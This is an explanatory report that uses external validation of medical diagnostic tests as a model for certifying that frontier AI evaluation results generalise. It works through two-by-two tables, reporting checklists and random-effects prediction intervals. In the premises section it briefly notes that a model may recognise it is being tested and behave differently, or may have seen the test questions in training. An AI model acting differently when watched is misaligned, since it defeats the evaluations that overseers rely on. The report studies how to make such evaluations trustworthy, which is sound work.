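# External validation in diagnostic medicine as a model for certifying that frontier AI evaluation results generalise

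## Diagnostic accuracy studies, frontier AI evaluations and the proposed transfer

External validation means checking how well a diagnostic test or prediction model performs on patients from a place, period or population that played no part in its development. A test developed at one hospital may perform less well at another, where patients may be older or less ill and the laboratory uses different machines, so medical researchers check it there. They also write up their studies under reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study must disclose. STARD is the guideline for diagnostic tests, and TRIPOD is the one for prediction models, which are formulas and programs that estimate a patient's risk.

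Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, face a similar question. They and outside bodies test these systems and publish scores, which readers take as evidence about tasks, users and conditions that nobody tested. A statement that a result holds in such cases is a generalisation claim. Researchers make these claims freely. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited published studies of language models and estimated that 52.5 percent of the abstracts frame their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a category, although the studies tested particular models. This report examines the proposal that external validation, as practised in medicine, could discipline such claims, and that an independent body could then issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that specified evidence supports a specified claim.

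### A study of 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a new blood test detects blood clots in the lung. In this invented example, 1,000 patients arrive with chest pain, and each has both the blood test and a CT scan. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) calls the test under evaluation, here the blood test, the index test. The scan is the reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition. It is still imperfect, because radiologists misread some scans. *STARD 2015* reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference free of error.

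The scans show clots in 100 patients and none in the other 900. Setting the two results against each other gives a two-by-two table:

| | Clot on scan | No clot on scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Blood test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative, here 810 out of 900, or 90 percent. Neither gives the chance that a patient who tests positive has a clot, which is what that patient most wants to know. The top row shows that 80 of the 170 patients who test positive have a clot, or 47 percent. This share depends on how common clots are. If only 20 patients in 1,000 have clots, the same sensitivity and specificity give 16 true positives and 98 false ones, so only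 14 percent of those who test positive have a clot.

All of this depends on a chosen cut-off, the concentration above which the blood test counts as positive. A lower cut-off might detect 92 of the 100 clots but produce 250 false alarms. To describe a test across every possible cut-off, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a clot has a higher reading than a randomly chosen patient without one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

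The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model that outputs probabilities must also be checked for calibration. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration as the agreement between a model's estimates and what then happens. Of the patients whose estimated risk of a clot is 20 percent, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have one. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. If all the estimates of a well-calibrated model were halved, the patients' order and the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who orders a scan at an estimated risk of 15 percent would send home people whose real risk is 20 percent.

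So far the study concerns one hospital. Bossuyt and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". Suppose that 60 of the 100 clots were large and 40 were small, and that the blood test found 57 of the large ones and 23 of the small ones, which together make the 80 it found. A second hospital, whose local doctors refer patients earlier, sees 20 large clots for every 80 small ones. If the blood test finds each kind at the same rate as before, it now finds 19 large clots and 46 small ones, and its sensitivity falls to 65 percent. The drop comes entirely from the change in case mix, meaning the make-up of the patients. A 95 percent confidence interval computed from the first hospital's 100 clots runs from about 71 to 87 percent, which excludes the second hospital's figure. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling patients like the first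 hospital's.

### A frontier AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also has only a few parts. Humanity's Last Exam is a useful example. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it with a large group of contributors because they wanted a harder test, as language models already scored above 90 percent on popular older ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam.

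The task set consists of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a definite answer on file. Evaluators usually test more than a bare model. They often place the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and they decide how much computing it may use on each question and whether its safeguards stay on. A system configuration is a named model version together with all these choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to record even which company's servers ran the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union that develops shared methods for testing AI.

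To run the exam, software sends each question to the system and collects the reply. A grader compares the reply with the answer on file and marks it right or wrong. The score is the percentage marked right, so a system that answers 1,500 of the 2,500 questions correctly scores 60 percent. Anyone with access can repeat the exercise, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the exam independently of the developers for its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. On calibration, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reported that frontier models were systematically overconfident in their answers when the exam was new.

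Many evaluations have no answer key, typically because there are several acceptable ways to complete the task. The grader is then often an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the first one's work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which a model must call on outside software tools. The mean score was 69.4 percent, but single runs ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, a difference of 18 tasks. The spread came partly from the system under test, which took different routes through the tasks on different runs, and partly from the grader, which drew up a new list of key points for each task on every run and marked against that list.

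### Reporting, validating and certifying

People who discuss evaluations often run together three acts that need separate names.

Reporting means disclosing what one did and found. The hospital reports its study when it publishes the table, says how it recruited the patients and names the cut-off. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats reporting as part of the last stage of an AI evaluation, after choosing and running the benchmark. A complete report can describe a poor test or a badly designed study. Collins and colleagues write that their own checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool", and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set the same limit on their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

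Validating a prediction model means testing it on data not used to develop it. If a hospital holds back 300 of its own 1,000 patients and checks the model on them, the validation is internal, because the test and development data come from the same source. If a team tests the finished model at four other hospitals, the validation is external. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence as development with internal validation, then external validation, then a study of whether the model benefits patients. Researchers rarely reach the last step, so external validation ends up as the deciding test before a model goes into use. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer to speak of evaluation. "Validated" suggests a permanent status,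 but tests at four hospitals only provide evidence about those hospitals.

The corresponding term in AI is external validity, which the international network defines as whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, along with internal validity and reproducibility.

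Certification differs in that it requires a second party to put its name to a conclusion. Suppose an independent body reads the results from all five hospitals and signs a statement that they support a sensitivity of at least 60 percent in emergency departments of a stated type. Others can then hold that body to the claim, even though it recruited no patients and ran no tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for something close to this in AI, with rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims and access to non-public information. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), developers should test their own models but "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". The commercial tools do not currently provide attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at three vendors, including Google, and found that none cryptographically signs its evaluation results,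 so readers have to trust that the developer's report is honest and complete.

The proposal also needs to define what a certificate asserts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes the descriptive claim that a model achieved a given score on a benchmark from the normative claim that it is safe enough. A certificate of generalisation falls between these claims, because it covers cases outside the test but does not establish whether the performance is good enough for any particular purpose.

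### The argument in six premises

The proposal can now be set out as an argument.

1. Complete reporting lets outsiders judge a claim.
2. Performance at several unseen sites predicts performance at the next one.
3. Frontier AI evaluations have counterparts to the index test, the patient and the reference standard.
4. They have counterparts to sites.
5. The test is independent of the system tested.
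6. The system tested is the system people go on to use.

Therefore an independent body can certify an evaluation that meets these conditions as supporting its generalisation claim.

In medicine, a site is a hospital or health system with its own patients, equipment and records. What "site" should mean for an AI system is open to dispute. The premises about reporting and unseen sites concern how medical evidence works, so they can be checked against the medical literature. The two premises about counterparts are that the parts of an AI evaluation correspond to the parts of a medical study. Researchers studying a blood test can largely take independence and sameness for granted, because a blood clot does not change when a test is due and a hospital can expect to buy the same product that was studied. A language model, however, may have seen the test questions in training or may behave differently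 when it recognises that it is being tested, and its developer can later change it under the same product name.

The argument depends on all six premises. If AI evaluations had no counterparts to sites, a certificate could cover only the tasks in the original test, and without the last premise it would cover a system that nobody is using.

Several groups have argued for parts of this, but none has made the whole argument. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the guideline for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent for their own reporting standard. Gringras and Salahshoor start from guidelines closer to diagnosis, including the AI extension of STARD, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that no such guideline covers the most common kind of capability study, which tests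 a named language model on a practical task, and they offer a 13-item checklist for these studies.

The part-by-part comparison between diagnostic accuracy studies and AI evaluations is most developed for medical AI. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) treats the evaluation of a medical model as medical research with a reference standard, which may be a diagnostic code in the patient's chart or the consensus of an expert panel. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes that every benchmark come with explicit claims and that hospital systems check those claims against their own data. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) instead models its stages of evaluation on the phases of drug trials.

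*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) applies external validation across sites to language-model agents almost unchanged, calling for results across institutions, patient subgroups, devices and periods. Those agents work in hospitals, so "site" keeps its ordinary meaning. Outside medicine, the closest equivalents are arrangements among testers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) analyses three joint exercises that national AI institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025. NIST has set up a programme in which outside organisations contribute datasets that nobody else can see, and NIST tests volunteered models on them in a closed environment. This design is also relevant to independence, because a model cannot have been trained on data its developer never had.

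Independence can also fail when a model detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a restricted claim report for such cases, which prints the developer's original claim beside the narrower claim that the evidence supports and explains why the claim was narrowed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses whether the system tested is the system used. It advises readers to treat a single study as "informative about a specific configuration" and warns that its findings may not transfer to a different model, another kind of task or less experienced users.

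## What STARD and TRIPOD ask authors to report

The argument's first premise is that complete reporting lets outsiders judge a claim. Medical researchers have been able to test this since STARD first appeared in 2003. Its founders were reacting to diagnostic studies that left out basic facts, such as how the team found its patients and how many dropped out before the analysis. Such omissions can hide a biased design. Bossuyt and colleagues mention studies that compare patients only with healthy people. A test usually looks better in these studies than in a clinic, where many people without the disease have another illness that can confuse the result.

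The first STARD list had 25 items, and two dozen journals published it. The 2015 revision has 30, and several of the additions are meant to restrain optimistic interpretation. Authors who follow the revision also state the test's intended use, their hypotheses and their planned sample size, so readers can compare the conclusions with what they planned to do.

TRIPOD followed in January 2015, after about five years of work. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (Collins, 2025) illustrates the problem TRIPOD addressed with 228 articles on prognostic models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Seventy percent of them omitted the model itself, for example its equation, so nobody else could have used it on a patient. Sixty-four percent did not describe how the researchers handled missing data, and 78 percent included no check of calibration.

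### The items that matter to another hospital

A doctor reading a study done elsewhere wants to know whether her patients, equipment and routines resemble those in the study. The table lists the STARD and TRIPOD items that help her judge this, with their checklist numbers.

| What authors disclose | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3 | 3 | 3b |
| Eligibility criteria | 6 | 7 | 6b |
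| How the team found and selected patients | 7, 9 | 8, 10 | 5a |
| Setting and location | 8 | 9 | 6a |
| Reference standard or outcome | 10b, 11 | 16a, 16b | 8a |
| Blinding | 13a, 13b | 17a, 17b | 8c, 9b |
| Unclear or missing results | 15, 16 | 19, 20 | 11 |
| Sample size | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Variation in accuracy | 17 | 21 | 12d, 23b |
| Participant flow | 19 | 24 | 20a |
| Confidence intervals | 24 | 31 | 23a |
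| How test data differ from development data | none | 29 | 16, 20c |

Intended use comes first because it determines which errors matter. More false alarms are acceptable in a test that decides who gets a scan than in a test that replaces the scan. Eligibility and recruitment then show who the patients were. In a consecutive series, the team enrols every eligible patient in order of arrival, while a convenience series consists of whoever was easy to enrol, and those patients may be unusually simple cases. TRIPOD+AI is more exact than STARD about setting, since its item 6a covers the number of centres as well as their location.

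Blinding concerns the people who apply the reference standard. A radiologist who knows that the blood test was positive may read an unclear scan as showing a clot, and the two results will then agree more often than they should.

Dropping unclear results can distort a study just as much. In the invented study of 1,000 patients, the blood test found 80 of 100 clots. Suppose 10 of the 20 missed clots had given borderline readings, and the team had dropped those patients as "indeterminate". Sensitivity would rise from 80 percent to 89 percent (80 out of 90), although the test had not improved. A reader would notice the ten missing patients in the participant flow diagram, which counts patients at every stage.

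*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a common recommendation to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. It also cites a review of COVID-19 models in which 79 percent of the validation studies had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

### What the newer versions add

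Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI in September 2025 with 18 new or modified items, several of which concern the data behind the system. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* asks authors to report who labelled the data and how experienced they were (item 12), and the make and model of the devices that captured it (item 13). Item 15b covers how the team developed the test, including any external evaluation. The checklist also asks authors to report whether the disease is distributed in their data as it would be among the intended patients (item 28), and to assess how any independent dataset differs from the development data (item 29).

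TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 checklist in 2024 and applies to both traditional statistical models and machine learning. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 parts. Under item 16, authors report differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors (the facts about a patient that go into the model). Under item 20c, they also compare how the important variables are distributed in the two datasets. Under item 22, they provide the full model so that outsiders can run and test it, or say what restricts access to it.

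TRIPOD-Cluster is a separate 19-item checklist for studies that pool data from several hospitals, practices or earlier studies. Researchers who follow it report how a model's performance varies between those sources. In their explanatory paper, Debray and colleagues write that external validation can use new patients from the same hospital in a later period, patients from another country, or children when the model was developed on adults. A random split of one dataset does not count, although researchers often call it external validation. It is a weak check even as internal validation, because in a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance.

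None of these checklists was designed for systems that generate text. Collins notes that TRIPOD+AI does not explicitly cover generative AI and directs researchers to TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025 for studies of large language models in medicine. Another guideline, CHART, covers chatbots that give health advice.

### Disclosing a validation and doing one

A study can satisfy all of these checklists without using data from outside the hospital where it began. TRIPOD+AI item 12c requires developers to specify their method of internal validation, which implies that they did some, but no item implies that they did external validation. Under item 4, authors state whether their study describes development, validation or both, so development alone is acceptable. Under item 23b, they report differences in performance between hospitals only "if examined". STARD-AI is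 similar. Item 15b applies "when applicable" and item 29 only "for external evaluation on an independent dataset", so a team with no independent dataset can write "not applicable".

This was a deliberate choice. Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Their glossary does say that evaluation data should represent the population in which doctors will use the model, but a glossary entry is not an item that authors must answer. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) warns that a model developed in one setting or country is not necessarily useful in another. It tells authors to describe the differences, but not to collect data in the second country.

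Stopping there is reasonable, because a first study of a new model is worth publishing even if it covers one hospital, and a reporting guideline that excluded such studies would keep them from being published. But any demand for data from other hospitals then has to come from someone else.

### Who asks for data from other hospitals

Regulators are in the strongest position to ask for such reporting. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that want to sell medical devices containing AI. FDA Law Blog's industry summary, *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, reports that performance validation should use data from different sites than those that supplied the training data. It also reports that companies should generally analyse performance by subgroup, including clinical site,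 sex, age and disease variables. Under that advice, a random split of one hospital's records would not be enough, and a company would have to check whether its device did worse at some hospitals. But the FDA headed every page of the draft "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and said in its announcement that the guidance was not for implementation at that time.

Journals have mostly used their power to enforce disclosure. *Radiology* made reporting checklists compulsory for all original research in February 2016, and *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017. An editor who enforces the checklist will catch a paper that fails to name its hospital, but the checklist gives no grounds for rejecting a paper because it names only one. Even disclosure depends on the journal. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*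 points out that the effect of STARD-AI rests on adoption by researchers, journals and regulators, and that its length may put authors off.

Pressure on study design comes instead from risk-of-bias tools, which researchers writing systematic reviews use to grade the studies they collect. QUADAS covers diagnostic accuracy studies, and PROBAST, updated in 2025 as PROBAST+AI, covers prediction models. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends using TRIPOD+AI together with PROBAST+AI, which it describes as a framework for assessing bias and applicability across participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Applicability is whether the study's patients and methods match the ones the reviewer cares about.

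QUADAS-3, the current version of the diagnostic tool, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers begin by stating their question and defining the ideal accuracy trial that would answer it, then judge real studies against that ideal. Another change is that reviewers now grade each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one grade (Rutjes, 2026, *QUADAS-3*). *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that different test settings may need separate assessments. One paper can therefore contain a sound estimate for the hospital that developed a test and a poor one for a clinic elsewhere.

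*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* used QUADAS-3 to assess studies of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. The reviewers judged 20 of 28 estimates to be at high risk of bias because of how the studies had chosen participants, and they had serious doubts about the applicability of also 20 of the 28. The faults included selected groups of patients, cut-offs chosen after the fact and the exclusion of equivocal results.

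Reviewers of AI studies have used an adaptation called QUADAS-AI, under which a lack of external testing does count against a study. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* graded 34 studies and found 94.1 percent of them at high risk of bias in the part concerning the index test, typically because the researchers had not tested the model on external data. However, reviewers assign this grade after a study has been published, and it does not oblige anyone to collect more data.

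### Whether the guidelines changed what authors write

The first STARD list improved reporting only slightly, by an average of 1.4 items in later evaluations, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. They conceded that publishing a list is not enough.

The same team scored studies in the two radiology journals against the same 29 items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined 114 studies in *European Radiology*, where the average number of items reported rose from 15.1 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) examined 66 studies in *Radiology*, where the median rose from 18.0 to 19.5. The percentages below are the shares of studies that adequately reported each item.

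| Item | *European Radiology* 2015 (42 studies) | *European Radiology* 2019 (72 studies) | *Radiology* 2015 (39 studies) | *Radiology* 2019 (27 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, location and dates | 52 | 60 | 56 | 63 |
| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 45 | 54 | 56 | 93 |
| Reference standard in replicable detail | 45 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| Blinding of those applying the reference standard | 21 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
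| Handling of missing data | 29 | 25 | 31 | 22 |
| Planned sample size | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Flow diagram | 21 | 50 | 38 | 96 |
| Two-by-two table | 10 | 19 | 5 | 11 |

Making STARD mandatory seems to have improved the reporting of some items. Nearly every study in *Radiology* now includes a flow diagram and reports how patients were selected. But the item that matters most to a reader at another hospital barely improved: three years after the rule took effect, 10 of the 27 studies still did not properly report where and when they had found their patients. Sample size may be hard to fix at the writing stage, because a team that never planned one has little to report. A two-by-two table, however, can be produced in minutes, and 24 of the 27 studies lacked one. Neither comparison included a journal without a STARD policy, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

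The evidence that TRIPOD improved reporting is weaker still. In *TRIPOD statement*, Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020) compared 32 articles published before the guideline with 38 published after it, all in leading general medical journals. Authors reported 74 percent of applicable items before and 76 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Articles in journals that required adherence were no more complete than the others.

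Methods did change over the same years. The share of articles that both developed a model and validated it externally rose from 31 to 39 percent, and the share devoted entirely to external validation rose from 13 to 26 percent. The researchers say they cannot attribute this to TRIPOD. If TRIPOD did contribute, it may have improved researchers' methods more than their reporting, although its stated purpose is to improve reporting. The survey was small, however, and its second period ended in 2017. A larger survey, *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, covers articles up to 2020 and found that median adherence was 43.9 percent before TRIPOD and 46.7 percent after it, with no article meeting every item.

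Recent studies of medical AI show that a study can validate a model externally and still report it poorly. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies, all of which had validated their models externally. The 22 that used machine learning met an average of 28.4 percent of the TRIPOD+AI items. None of these 22 fully explained its sample size, and only one provided the full model to the required standard. Only 3 of the 53 studies, two of them using machine learning, adequately described how the validation data differed from the development data. Without that description, readers cannot tell whether a model that did well at a second hospital was tested on substantially different data or on data much like the first hospital's.

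The 28.4 percent figure needs some care because the studies came out before TRIPOD+AI existed and an item earned credit only if every element of it was present. But the older TRIPOD checklist already had an item on differences between the two datasets, and only 1 of the 31 studies that used conventional statistics satisfied it.

Studies also commonly score well on reporting checklists without validating their models externally. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* scored 34 imaging studies on CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. They averaged 71 percent, and at least nine in ten described their internal validation, but only 11 had validated their models externally. *Systematic review of artificial intelligence and radiomics for preoperative prediction* covers 11 studies of throat cancer. Their adherence to TRIPOD was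 74.5 percent, and 6 had external validation.

Even teams with data from several hospitals often don't report how the hospitals differ. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* reviewed 30 studies of oesophageal cancer and found that 35.71 percent of the multi-centre ones quantified these differences. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, 5 of 28 studies reported how they handled them. Reviewers score the checklists differently, so overall percentages can't be compared across reviews, but this item often scores low.

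### A complete paper about one hospital

Authors sometimes cite a guideline as if following it were evidence of quality. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it complies with the core principles of STARD-AI. The study had 25 patients with each of two liver cancers, and the compliance statement describes the model's robustness in terms of 1,000 rounds of bootstrapping and a simulation that perturbed the data. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the patients already in the dataset. It shows how much a result depends on which of those patients were included, but it does not add patients from other hospitals.

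A perfectly reported paper can still leave much unknown, as an invented example shows. A hospital develops a program that estimates the risk of a lung clot from a patient's heart trace and routine blood results. The team enrols 6,000 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain, trains the program on 4,000 chosen at random and tests it on the other 2,000, of whom 200 have clots. The program detects 176 of the 200, a sensitivity of 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 83 to 92 percent). It raises false alarms for 180 of the 1,800 patients without clots, a specificity of 90 percent.

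The authors fill in every line of STARD-AI, so an editor could find nothing missing. They name the hospital, the dates and the make of the heart monitors. They explain their sample size, account for every patient in a flow diagram and confirm that the radiologists who read the scans had not seen the program's output. For item 15b they write that they split the data at random and did no external evaluation, and for item 29 they write "not applicable". Under limitations they say that the study took place at one hospital.

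Now suppose that doctors at this hospital order a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots, only when they already suspect a clot. The program has learned that having a D-dimer result at all is a sign of danger. Among the 1,800 patients without clots, 300 had the test, and the program wrongly flagged 150 of them. It wrongly flagged only 30 of the 1,500 who did not have the test. The random split could not expose the problem, because the same doctors ordered the tests for patients on both sides of the split.

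At a second hospital, nurses order a D-dimer for everyone who arrives with chest pain. If the program again flags half of the patients who have a result, it will wrongly flag 900 of the 1,800 patients without clots, giving it a specificity of 50 percent.

A doctor at the second hospital who reads the paper closely can discover that nobody has tested the program elsewhere. She may also notice D-dimer among the inputs and become suspicious. The first premise holds to that extent, because complete reporting lets an outsider see that a claim about her hospital would have no support. But she would have to run the program on her own hospital's patients to learn that its specificity there is 50 percent.

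## How performance at an unseen hospital is estimated

A certificate helps the doctor at the second hospital only if she can learn from it roughly how well the program will perform before she runs it on her own patients. The argument's second premise is that results from several hospitals outside the development data can be used to predict this. Researchers therefore need a way to estimate, from those results, how the program will perform at a hospital where it has not been tested.

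### From a random split to another country

The table lists the kinds of test from least to most demanding, according to how much the test patients differ from the development patients.

| Test | Who the test patients are | What can differ from development |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random part of one dataset | Nothing, except by chance |
| Cross-validation | Everyone in the dataset, one random group at a time | Nothing, except by chance |
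| Later period | People who came to the same hospital after the development patients | Treatments, equipment and kinds of patient that have changed since |
| Different hospital | Patients of a hospital that supplied no development data | Referral habits, laboratory methods and record-keeping as well |
| Different country or level of care | Patients in another health system, or family doctors' patients when development took place in hospitals | How common the disease is and who gets tested, as well |

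The first two rows are internal validation and the other three are external. Splitting existing records by date comes close to the later-period test, but Debray and colleagues note that this usually still differs from running a separate study afterwards.

In cross-validation, researchers randomly divide the patients into groups, usually five or ten. They develop a temporary model on all the groups but one, test it on the remaining group, and repeat this until each group has been the test group once. They then develop the final model on all the patients and use the average of the test results as the estimate of its performance.

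This makes better use of the data than a single split. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed how unreliable a single split can be. They drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and built models to predict death within 28 days. A model built on the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, models tested on the same patients used to train them had AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1. Holding back a random 30 percent of patients for testing gave estimates that were too low on average and varied widely. The problem disappeared in very large samples.

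Cross-validation would still have missed the D-dimer problem, for the same reason that the random split did.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

A team with records from five hospitals could develop a model at four of them and test it at the fifth, but the result would depend on which hospital it left out. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* illustrates this with a model for patients who have had a bleed around the brain. It concludes that the choice of validation data can heavily affect the result and so give a false impression of the model.

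Internal-external cross-validation removes the choice by leaving out every hospital in turn:

1. Set aside all the patients from hospital A.
2. Develop a model on hospitals B, C, D and E, repeating every step of the original procedure, including the selection of predictors.
3. Test that model on hospital A, and record its AUC and calibration with their margins of error.
4. Put A back, set B aside and start again, until each hospital has been the test once.
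5. Compare the five results, and develop the final model on the patients of all five.

The only change from ordinary cross-validation is that the groups are hospitals. This shows whether a model relies on local habits, because a model that has learned the habits of hospitals B, C, D and E has to work on patients from hospital A.

The results can be reassuring, as they were for ISARIC 4C, a model that estimates the risk of deterioration in adults with COVID-19. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. Collins and colleagues report that the developers left out one region at a time and got an AUC between 0.75 and 0.77 each time. This is good evidence about UK regions but weaker evidence about single hospitals, because the model can do badly at one hospital even if its average for the region is good.

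Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, used 21,395 samples from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, to predict which of 21 pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection carried. The average AUC fell from 0.77 on a random split to 0.68 when they left out one hospital at a time. They call the second test only "quasi-external", and all seven hospitals belong to the same surveillance network.

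Researchers can also leave out whole countries. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of models for patients with HIV, which researchers checked by leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa or Malawi. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that because the rotation can only use places in the dataset, it does not guarantee that a model will carry over to care settings or populations that the dataset lacks.

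The method tests a series of temporary models. The final model is trained on every hospital, so it is never tested at an unseen one. A certifying body usually can't redevelop a finished product five times, so it would have to test that product at several new hospitals. Both approaches give one result per hospital, and the same calculation applies to both sets of results.

### The range for the next hospital

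Suppose five hospitals test a model for detecting lung clots and obtain AUCs of 0.85, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.81. Each AUC has a standard error of 0.02, the typical size of the error from testing a limited number of patients. If the model performed equally well at all five hospitals, chance errors of that size would rarely produce a range as wide as 0.74 to 0.85, so its performance probably does differ between some of them.

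A random-effects model separates real differences between hospitals from chance. It treats each hospital's true AUC, the figure that an unlimited supply of its patients would give, as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed AUC is the true AUC plus a chance error. The mean μ is the average performance across hospitals of this kind, and the standard deviation τ measures how far individual hospitals tend to be from that average.

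The variance of the five observed AUCs is 0.00175. Chance accounts for 0.02², or 0.0004, which leaves 0.00135 as the estimate of τ². The estimate of μ is the unweighted mean, 0.80, because all five results are equally precise. Its standard error is √(0.00175 ÷ 5), or about 0.019. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.75 to 0.85. The multiplier 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which statisticians use when they have estimated a variance from a few observations.

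This interval concerns the average hospital, and the next hospital may not be average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, therefore proposed a prediction interval for the true result in a new study:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies or hospitals. With five hospitals, there are three degrees of freedom and t is 3.18. The square root of 0.00135 + 0.00035 is 0.041. Multiplying this by 3.18 gives 0.13, so the prediction interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.93.

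A certificate about untested hospitals needs the prediction interval. If the certifying body required an AUC of at least 0.75, the confidence interval would barely meet that requirement, even though one of the five hospitals scored 0.74. The prediction interval shows that a sixth hospital could plausibly score 0.67.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate that a mean and its confidence interval do not show how much results vary between trials. They took eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein that doctors give to critically ill patients. The results of these trials agreed closely. They then made up 80 trials with wildly scattered results but exactly the same mean and standard error of the mean.

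Having few hospitals widens the prediction interval in two ways. The mean is uncertain, and five results are too few to estimate τ² well, so t is 3.18 instead of the 1.96 that would apply if τ² were known. If the number of hospitals grew and the estimated spread stayed the same, the intervals would change as follows.

| Hospitals | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for the next hospital |
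|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

Testing more hospitals would eventually shrink the confidence interval to a point, but the prediction interval would stop narrowing at about 0.73 to 0.87 because the differences between hospitals would remain.

### How far to trust the prediction interval

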